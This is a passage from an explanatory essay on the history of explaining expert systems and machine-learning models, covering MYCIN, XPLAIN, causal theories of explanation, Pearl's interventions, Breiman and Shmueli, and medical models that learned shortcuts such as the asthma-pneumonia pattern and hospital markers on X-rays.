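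The missing steps matter most when a doctor has to decide whether to break the rule. Clancey points out that if the infection could kill the child, it may be right to prescribe tetracycline and accept the damage to the teeth. Someone who knows only the rule cannot weigh that damage against the risk of death.

He also describes an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley. Cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not made the trip, because unusual winds had carried the fungus there. MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed these cases, but a doctor who understood how the disease spreads could work out what had happened. In both examples, knowing the causes helps a doctor tell what to expect when the usual circumstances change. Whether a medical explanation must always include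 causes is still in dispute.

### What else the rules left out

Some of MYCIN's rules went from causes to effects and others from effects to causes, and nothing in them marked the difference. One rule made *E. coli* a possible culprit if a patient with bacterial meningitis was taking corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system. Another used the amount of protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which the infection raises, to help decide what type of meningitis the patient had. Both rules went from an observation to a diagnosis, so a doctor who saw them in a trace would need to know some medicine to tell which observation was a cause. The flagpole and its shadow raised the same problem for the D-N model.

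A trace could also mislead doctors about which facts were medically relevant. One rule about alcoholism applied only to patients over 17. MYCIN's developers added the age condition to spare doctors a pointless question, because they assumed that younger patients were not alcoholics. In the trace, the condition looked like part of the evidence about the bacteria. Age helps explain MYCIN's output, since the program would not have applied the rule to a 16-year-old alcoholic, but it does not help explain the infection.

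Adding causal steps raises the question of where to stop. Clancey notes that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. He thinks people are satisfied once an explanation reaches a familiar idea, such as that discoloured teeth are undesirable. But a familiar explanation can be false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research had since discredited this explanation, although it still led students to the right diagnosis.

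Many cases had no complete causal account to add. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. He also said that most of MYCIN's causal rules described medical complications that were hard to express in terms of anatomical relations and bodily processes.

### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and his colleague Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which separated medical knowledge from the strategy for using it. MYCIN had tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so that order was often the only answer to "Why did you ask this question first?" NEOMYCIN had general rules of strategy, such as considering the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones, and a classification of diseases to apply them to. For instance, it would ask the broader question of whether the patient's defences were weakened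 before asking about a low white blood cell count, as a doctor would.

This made the order of the questions easier to explain but did not supply the missing justifications. NEOMYCIN labeled some links between findings and diseases as causal, but Clancey says that none of the programs he discusses used the causal models or statistical studies that justify their rules.

He also wrote a small program to show how such justifications might look. It related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

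Clancey thought that it would often be impractical for a program to make its diagnoses from this causal story, because doctors cannot observe many of the steps. They usually work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. On his account, experts diagnose ordinary cases from learned associations and turn to causes when something is unusual or when they want to check that everything fits. A program built this way would need one body of knowledge to reach its answers and another to justify them.

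In his 1993 notes, Clancey regarded the justifications as records of why someone wrote a rule, useful for interpreting and improving it later. He had once thought of them as objective evidence that the rule was correct.

### How XPLAIN derived a program from causes

William Swartout worked on the same problem with the Digitalis Advisor, an existing program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not much higher than its useful one. The program explained itself by translating its code into English. For example, when a patient had too much calcium in the blood, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it could not explain why calcium mattered. Swartout compares such a program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

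The people who wrote the program had known why calcium mattered, but they had not put this knowledge into the code. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the advisory program itself and kept a record of how it did so. It started with two bodies of knowledge. One was a model of causes and effects in digitalis treatment. The other was a set of general principles about what to do, such as this one for avoiding an overdose:

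- Look for any condition that can cause a dangerous change which too much of the drug can also cause.
- If the patient has that condition, reduce the dose. Otherwise, leave it as it is.

XPLAIN searched the causal model for conditions that fitted the principle. Low potassium was one because, like too much digitalis, it makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of the rhythm. XPLAIN therefore wrote a step that checks the patient's potassium level and reduces the dose if that level is low. When a doctor asked why the finished program needed the potassium level, it could answer with this causal reasoning.

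The explanation was still faithful, because XPLAIN had used those causal facts to write the code. If someone deleted the link between potassium and the heart's rhythm from the model and ran XPLAIN again, the new program would not include the potassium check.

Building the causal model also exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis and reduced their dose accordingly. The disease did not fit XPLAIN's conditions for combining such reductions, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, which makes the drug build up in the body, and that the program should account for it in a different part of the calculation. The old program's trace had described the reduction accurately, but nothing in it suggested that the reasoning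 was wrong.

XPLAIN's causal links did not specify how strong each effect was, so the developer had to supply the numbers. In one example, the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because of high calcium. It can justify lowering the dose but not the choice of 0.8. XPLAIN had also rewritten only parts of the Digitalis Advisor. Swartout calls its explanations superior based on examples, which are convincing, but he does not report testing whether doctors understood or used the advice better.

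### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in 1980. The other 61 responded from a group of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who received the questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for such programs on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

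| The program should … | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

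The doctors rated explanation highest of all 15. This does not show that they cared more about explanation than accuracy, because the two statements about errors set a standard of perfection, which human consultants do not meet either. The survey had no question about whether they would accept a less accurate program in return for better explanations.

Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty to all American physicians, since nearly everyone in the sample had academic ties. The doctors were also rating a general wish for explanation, and "explain" could cover both a list of rules and a causal justification. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program should justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms.

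### Building the explanation separately

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that existing explanations were little more than a record of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. They proposed an alternative, first presented in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), in which the expert system reaches its answer and a separate problem-solving process then constructs an explanation of it.

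This gives designers much more freedom. The expert system can use whatever shortcuts work, while the explanation follows an order that makes sense to a doctor and includes the causes that the rules omit. For the tetracycline rule, the explainer could describe the damage to the teeth even though MYCIN had no information about it. Unlike Swartout, the designers would not have to derive the whole program from a causal model.

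The risk is that the explanation no longer matches the reasoning that produced the answer. Swartout had described this problem in programs that display explanations written in advance. A programmer can change the code without changing the text, which then no longer describes what the program does. Swartout did accept some inaccuracy. Teachers often tell "white lies", simplified accounts that prepare a student for the correct one, and he suggested that a program could do the same with older, simpler versions of itself. But his proposal included a record of how the versions differed, so that the program could later explain how it really worked. A separate explainer has no such safeguard unless its designers add one.

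Suppose the hospital in the scanner example added a separate explainer that contained a lot of information about chest X-rays but did not check what the model had responded to. Of the images the model flags, 80% show a lung opacity, so the explainer could usually point to one and describe the pneumonia that had probably caused it. A doctor might well find this explanation persuasive, and it would often be right about the patient, but it would be wrong about why the model flagged the image. She would have reason to suspect a problem only with the other 20% of flagged images, which show no opacity.

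## 1984 to 2010: causal theories of explanation, and prediction as a separate goal in statistics

XPLAIN could answer doctors' questions because Swartout had given it a list of causes and effects. He did not have to settle what makes one thing a cause of another. Philosophers were working on that question in the same years, because the flagpole and barometer examples had convinced many of them that an explanation has to cite causes. Between 1984 and 2003 they developed three main accounts of how explanations cite causes. Over roughly the same period, some statisticians began to treat prediction as a separate goal, which may require a different model from the one that best explains the data.

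### Salmon's causal processes

In Salmon's causal-mechanical theory of 1984, explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it or make it up. Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* called Salmon's book the most interesting general treatment of explanation since Hempel's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon defined a causal process as one that can carry a mark. If someone scuffs a baseball, the scuff stays on the ball as it flies. Salmon called a moving shadow a pseudo-process because it cannot carry a mark. You can distort the shadow by holding your hand in the light, but the distortion disappears when you take your hand away. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and both are dented.

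In the flagpole example, sunlight is a causal process, and the pole interacts with it by blocking some of the light. Nothing travels back from the shadow to determine the pole's height. Similarly, a fall in air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, but no causal process runs from the barometer's low reading to the weather.

Christopher Hitchcock objected in 1995 that the theory does not identify which features of a process matter. When a player hits a billiard ball, the cue gives it momentum and may also leave a chalk mark on it. The ball carries both to the next collision, but only the momentum helps explain where the balls go. The example of the man who takes birth control pills raises the same problem, since the pills do dissolve and enter his bloodstream.

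In the scanner model, too, the pixels that show the lungs and the pixels that show the marker are all connected to the output by electrical signals in the computer. Someone could trace every signal without noticing that only the marker made a difference.

Salmon revised the theory in 1994 so that a causal process is one that carries a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. This did not answer Hitchcock's objection, because a billiard ball carries several such quantities. In 1997 Salmon conceded the point and proposed that an explanation needs both causal processes and statistical relevance. That works for the scanner model, where the marker screens off the lung opacity. It also distinguishes between the two hospitals in the discussion of screening off, because only the second has a process that runs from an earlier X-ray, through the staff's decision, to the marker. According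 to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the combination probably will not always work, because rival causal claims can agree on both the probabilities and the processes.

Large systems are a further difficulty. Suppose a gas expands into a bigger container and we want to explain its final pressure. Nobody could trace the paths of some 6 × 10²³ molecules. Even a complete trace would omit the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. Similarly, a trace of one image through a network's seven million weights would not show that the model also flags all the other images with the marker.

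### Mechanisms

In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed that many explanations describe a mechanism, which consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. The steps missing from MYCIN's tetracycline rule describe such a mechanism. The entities include the drug and the child's growing bones and teeth, the activities include binding and discolouring, and the organisation includes the drug's arrival while the tissue is still forming. Douglas notes in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that Machamer and his colleagues were writing mainly about molecular biology and neuroscience and did not claim that every explanation takes this form.

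On this account, the sun shines, its light travels and the pole blocks some of it, and together these produce the shadow. The shadow does nothing to produce the pole. The air that presses on a barometer is one of the parts that make a storm, but the barometer itself is not.

The definition does not settle which parts belong to a mechanism. Suppose the computer that runs the scanner model has a light that blinks whenever the model produces an output. The light is an entity, and blinking is an activity. In a 2007 book, Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes the part. Covering the light does not alter the flags, so the light is not part of the mechanism. This is a good answer, but it identifies the parts of a mechanism by what happens when someone changes them, which is the central idea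 of the third theory.

### Woodward's interventionism

Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), held that one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is an ideal experiment, which a person need not be able to carry out. To test whether a barometer's reading affects the weather, for example, an intervention would have to meet these conditions:

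- It changes the reading.
- It takes over control of the reading, so that the air pressure no longer determines it.
- It has no effect on the weather except through the reading.
- It is independent of anything else that affects the weather.

Pushing the needle down with a finger meets all four conditions, and no storm follows. Changing the air pressure would fail the third, because air pressure affects the weather directly.

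According to Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if its causes had been different. For example, when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and a 12-metre pole would have cast a 12-metre one. The shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, because the pole stays the same height when the shadow lengthens in the evening.

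In this theory, a generalisation can explain without being a strict law, as long as it continues to hold under some interventions. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until the weight is too great, but this rule still explains how far the spring stretches under a small weight. Woodward's theory also provides a better defence of Scriven's ink bottle example. Someone who says you knocked the bottle over is claiming that it would have stayed upright if you hadn't, and they can know this without knowing any law.

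Critics have objected that the theory is circular, because its conditions for an intervention already mention causes and effects. Woodward accepted that he had not defined causation in non-causal terms, but replied that we can test whether a barometer's reading affects the weather without assuming the answer. We do need to know about other causal relations, such as what moves the needle. His reply seems right, and experimenters do work this way, but it doesn't explain what causation consists of.

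### Whether some explanations are non-causal

All three theories face the objection that some good explanations do not cite causes. Douglas repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If you throw a bundle of sticks into the air and take a photograph, more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many directions but vertical in only one. If every direction is equally likely, about 71% of the sticks will be closer to horizontal.

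In the other example, air force instructors noticed that pilots did worse after praise and better after criticism. Regression to the mean explains this. An unusually good flight is partly due to luck, so the next one will probably be worse whether or not anyone praises the pilot.

A defender of causal theories can reply that these explanations still rely on causal information, such as that the throw favours no direction and that praise has little effect. But that information is not enough without the geometry or the statistics. Woodward was more flexible, and suggested that some explanations show what would have been different without describing any possible intervention, such as explaining the stability of planetary orbits by the number of dimensions of space. The sticks fit this suggestion, since the pattern would disappear if they could turn only within a single vertical plane.

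Woodward and Ross leave open whether there are non-causal answers to why-questions, and note that if there are, a better theory of causation will provide only part of a theory of explanation. Lipton's examples do seem to be genuine explanations, but they explain a pattern across many cases. Explaining why a particular pilot flew badly on a particular day still requires citing causes.

### Pearl's notation for seeing and doing

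The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out his mathematical treatment of interventions in *Causality* (2000). He wrote P(Y | X) for the probability of Y among cases where we observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside. The two probabilities can differ in the scanner example.

| What someone observes or does | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|
| Observes a lung opacity on an image | 0.8 |
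| Paints a lung opacity into an image | 0.5 |
| Observes the marker on an image | 1 |
| Paints the marker into an image | 1 |
| Erases the marker from an image | 0 |

The edits apply to images picked at random from the hospital's files. The model flags an image with probability 1 if it has the marker and 0 if it does not, so the difference between the first two rows depends only on how many of the images have the marker:

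P(flag | opacity) = (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.8

P(flag | do(opacity)) = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.5

Among images that already show an opacity, 80% carry the marker. Painting opacities into random images doesn't add markers, so the share with a marker stays at 50%. Removing opacities also leaves the probability of a flag at 0.5.

Pearl showed that one can sometimes calculate the result of an intervention without carrying it out. The hospital could have calculated the 0.5 from its ordinary records if it had known that illness produces both the opacity and the marker and that an opacity does not itself lead staff to use the portable scanner. That last assumption is false at the second hospital, where staff choose the scanner after looking at an earlier X-ray. If someone painted an opacity into the earlier X-ray there, staff would use the portable scanner 80% of the time, and the model would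 flag the next image with probability 0.8. The same change at the first hospital would leave the probability at 0.5.

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs:

- **Association:** How often does the model flag images that show an opacity? 80% of the time.
- **Intervention:** How often would it flag images if someone painted an opacity into them? 50% of the time.
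- **Counterfactual:** Would it have flagged this patient's image if her lungs had been clear? If her image has the marker, yes.

The answers on one rung generally don't determine those on the rung above. The 50% is an average over all the images, so we can't apply it to a patient whose image we know has the marker. A counterfactual question keeps everything else about her case as it was. Such questions are hard to answer about a patient's treatment, because no doctor can both give her a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. They are easier to answer about an AI model, because someone can edit the image and run the program again.

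### Breiman's two cultures

Many researchers drew causal conclusions without experiments or causal diagrams. They chose a formula, such as a linear regression, fitted it to their data and took the size of each factor's coefficient as a measure of the factor's importance. The statistician Leo Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as predicting smog in Los Angeles, thought this practice had done much harm.

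Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, such as a patient's test results into survival or death. He described two cultures among people who analyse data. Data modellers assume that a certain kind of formula describes what happens in the box, estimate its parameters and check how well it fits the data. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for any procedure that accurately predicts the outputs for new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which also included many people in other fields.

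His main complaint was that conclusions from a fitted formula are about the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the formula is a poor match. The usual checks often failed to reveal a poor match. In a simulation with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved.

He also pointed out that very different formulas can fit equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting equations will have errors within 1% of the best. Each equation suggests that different variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. He also found it in neural networks. When he trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions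 with about the same error.

Breiman proposed instead to aim for accurate predictions first and then try to understand them. His preferred method was the random forest, which builds many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by voting. On a set of handwritten digits from ZIP codes, a single tree misclassified 17.1% of the test cases and a forest 6.2%. A forest is much harder to understand than a single tree, but Breiman thought people could still extract information from it.

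He illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, and 19 variables for each patient. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard data model in medicine, reduced it to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the errors increased. They increased most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. In the regression, variables 7 and 11 had appeared most important, but with only those two its error rate rose to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

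This is good evidence that the regression's coefficients were a poor guide to which variables carried the information. The evidence is weaker because Breiman used the same 155 patients to choose the variables and to test them. His test also does not show that variables 12 and 17 affected who survived. If someone applied it to the scanner model, treating the model's flags as predictions of lung opacities, scrambling the markers would raise the error rate from 20% to 50%. The test would therefore rate the marker as extremely important, even though printing it on an X-ray does nothing to the patient's lungs. Breiman wanted to learn from the black box how inputs and outputs are associated, which is on the first rung of Pearl's ladder.

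### Shmueli's three goals

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguished three goals of statistical modelling. Descriptive modelling summarises data compactly. Predictive modelling aims to predict new or future observations. Explanatory modelling tests causal explanations.

Shmueli used "explanatory modelling" to mean what researchers in fields such as economics and psychology were doing, which was mostly fitting regressions to observational data. The causal interpretation came from their theory. This is a weak way to test a causal claim, because a regression can be consistent with a causal theory without ruling out other explanations for the association. Shmueli acknowledged that better methods exist, including experiments and Pearl's diagrams.

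Explanation and prediction call for different choices throughout a study. Someone explaining the quality of a wine should consider the barrel that held it, but someone predicting the quality while the grapes are still on the vine can't, because nobody knows yet which barrel it will be. Missing data make it harder to test a theory, but a gap in a company's accounts may help predict fraud. Shmueli (2019) added that explanatory models describe the average member of a population, while predictive models concern individuals. Del Giudice (2024) draws a similar contrast between classical statistics, where the aim is to represent causal relations with little bias, and machine learning, which often predicts new cases better.

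Researchers often confused explanation with prediction. Of 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, only 52 made predictive claims based on data, and only seven of those built or tested their predictions properly. A common mistake was to report a model's fit to the data it was built from as its predictive power.

Shmueli thought a model could have both explanatory power and predictive accuracy, each to some degree, and she recommended reporting both. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, still predicted well enough for sailors to navigate by it long after scientists had rejected its account of the heavens.

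### How a false model can predict better than the true one

It seems natural to expect the true model to make the best predictions. Shmueli used a standard result to show why it may not. If we measure error by the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome, the expected prediction error (EPE) for a new case has three parts:

EPE = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in outcomes that would remain even if we had the right formula with exactly the right numbers in it. Bias is how far the model's average prediction would be from the truth if we fitted it to many different samples. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one sample to another. A researcher who wants to explain tries above all to avoid bias, whereas one who wants to predict can accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

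Suppose an outcome depends partly on a factor x, with a true coefficient of 0.3. The factor is standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and uncorrelated with the other predictors. The noise has a variance of 4, and two researchers have data on 20 cases. One researcher fits the true model, which includes x, and the other leaves x out.

The second researcher's predictions are off by 0.3x, and the average of (0.3x)² is 0.09. The first researcher avoids this bias but has to estimate the coefficient from 20 noisy cases. The variance of that estimate is about 4/20, or 0.20.

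| Part of the expected error | True model, with x | False model, without x |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.09 |
| Variance from estimating the coefficient of x | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total | 4.20 | 4.09 |

The other predictors add the same amount to both totals, so the table leaves them out. The false model predicts better because the estimate of 0.3 is so unreliable that, with normally distributed noise, about a quarter of samples would give it the wrong sign.

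In general, leaving out one such predictor improves predictions when the noise variance is greater than the number of cases times the squared coefficient. Here the noise variance is 4 and the product is 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. With 45 or more cases, the true model would predict better. Breiman's hepatitis data may contain a real example, since logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% with all 19 variables and 15.7% with variable 12 alone.

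The false model is still worse for explaining the outcome. If x is the dose of a drug and 0.3 is its real effect, someone relying on the false model would conclude that changing the dose makes no difference. Yarkoni (2017) makes the same point about psychology, where an implausible model can predict behaviour better than one closer to the truth. He accepts that explanation and prediction may be compatible in principle, but thinks they often conflict in practice.

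More data would remove this conflict, but it would not solve the problem with the barometer or the scanner model. Even after a hospital had collected ten million X-rays, the marker would still predict lung opacities without causing them. A good prediction may therefore fail to explain either because the true model is too hard to estimate or because the most convenient predictor is not a cause.

### Douglas on prediction as a test of explanation

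Douglas agreed that explanation and prediction are different but thought philosophers had separated them too sharply. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph that said explanations matter because they help us anticipate and control events. Douglas wanted to recover that idea without reviving the symmetry thesis.

She required an explanation only to help people make new predictions, which they can then test, not to predict the event it explains. These predictions need not follow deductively from the explanation. A causal explanation lets us think through what would happen in a similar situation. For example, if we explain rain by low air pressure, we will predict rain whenever the pressure is low. We will then find that it sometimes stays dry, and learn that temperature and moisture matter too.

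Her proposal deals well with some of the old counterexamples. A doctor cannot predict that a particular patient with untreated syphilis will develop paresis, but can predict that people treated early will not. Darwin's theory does not predict new species, but Douglas points out that it does predict which fossils will be found together, so no human fossil should turn up beside a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots makes no testable predictions of this kind.

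Douglas also used prediction to respond to the philosopher J. D. Trout, who had argued that the feeling of understanding is unreliable because people easily become overconfident about a story once they know how it ended. She accepted this and concluded that we should judge an explanation by whether its predictions succeed. In her view, explanations are valuable because we cannot work out all the consequences of what we know, and explanations help us see which ones to test.

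Prediction is a good test of an explanation only if the cases are well chosen. The explanation "the model flags lung opacities" yields new predictions every day, and 80% of them are right. Douglas says that when two explanations lead to similar predictions, scientists should look for cases where the predictions differ. The doctor could compare the images that have an opacity or a marker but not both, or have someone retouch an image. Predictions about interventions are the most useful here because they test the causal claim directly.

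Other writers accepted parts of this view. In 2008 Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, argued that predictive ability should play only a minor role in judging an explanation. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replied that this went against centuries of scientific practice. In *State of the field*, Magnus and Douglas (2013) argued more cautiously that predictions of unexpected results have only instrumental value, and that scientists could in principle get the same assurance in other ways but rarely can in practice.

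Machine learning has made it harder to say that explanations matter only for the predictions they yield. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately without explaining how they fold. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, report an argument by Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović that explanations are also valuable because they provide understanding and satisfy curiosity. On this view, scientists can use predictions to test explanations, but they would still have reason to look for an explanation of protein folding even if AlphaFold2 never made a mistake.

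Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, propose to reunite explanation and prediction by building AI systems around reusable mechanisms. Such a system would explain by discovering mechanisms and predict by running them. They doubt that training for accurate prediction alone will produce such a system, and cite an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the researchers did not find Newtonian mechanics when they probed what the models had learned.

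## 2015 to 2026: accurate medical models that relied on the wrong features

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models learned that asthma lowers this risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, but a hospital that acted on this pattern could have sent home people who were in serious danger.

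### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

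The asthma rule came from a less accurate system that learned if-then rules from the data. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract on the website of the science association AAAS, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so hospitals had usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

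A hypothetical example shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among those with asthma, 5% die if they get intensive care, but 20% would die if treated at home. If every patient with asthma in the records got intensive care, an accurate model will predict a 5% risk for them. That prediction is correct as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because the model rates them as low-risk, 20% of them will die. In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(death | asthma), but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

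As with the scanner model, testing on held-back cases would not reveal the problem, because those patients got the same care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers only need to know how many patients will die under the usual care.

The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but was easy to correct by changing one weight. They assumed the networks had learned it too, and they knew several ways to fix it. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women also got unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

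For their reanalysis, Caruana and colleagues used a model that people can read, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f is a curve or a heat map that a doctor can inspect. The dataset had 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and 46 features. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care.

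Anyone who can read this model has a faithful explanation of each output. But Caruana and colleagues stress that its curves reflect correlations, and that retraining it with added or removed features would change some of them. Doctors could easily see the asthma pattern in the model, but they had to know about intensive care to recognise the danger. More data of the same kind would not supply the correct risk, because measuring it would require withholding care from people with asthma. Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical.

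### X-ray models that could recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test images.

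| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai test, pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but it was no better than the others at telling sick from healthy patients within either hospital. It probably did well on the pooled images because it could tell the hospitals apart. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

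Zech and colleagues also varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training and test data, while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but was only 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed little except the link between hospital and pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

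A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to show that it came from the NIH.

Another network correctly identified whether portable scans at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues thus showed that a network could recognise the department, but not that the pneumonia model relied on it. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) overstates this evidence by describing the study as showing that a pneumonia model had learned to recognise an emergency-room device linked to a higher rate of pneumonia.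 Pneumonia was actually more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than among the emergency patients (32.8%).

They also point out that a shortcut may work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. As with asthma, the treatment creates the correlation that the model learns. The model would do well on images of treated patients anywhere, but might miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

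### How researchers identified the shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported many models that accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained similar models to find out what they relied on. The first dataset followed the usual practice of taking positive and negative images from different sources. It had 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

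In an article from their university's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", because a model can learn to separate the two groups by recognising each image's source. In the scanner example, the marker would appear on every image with an opacity and on no others. A network that used only the marker would then make no errors, and nothing in the training data would lead it to use the lungs.

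When DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from Valencia, Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance. Models trained on the Valencia images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative images from Valencia came from the same region. Simpler models did no better. The drop in performance remained when the researchers counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in the labels did not seem to explain it.

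DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to an output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team also trained networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often added or removed markers too.

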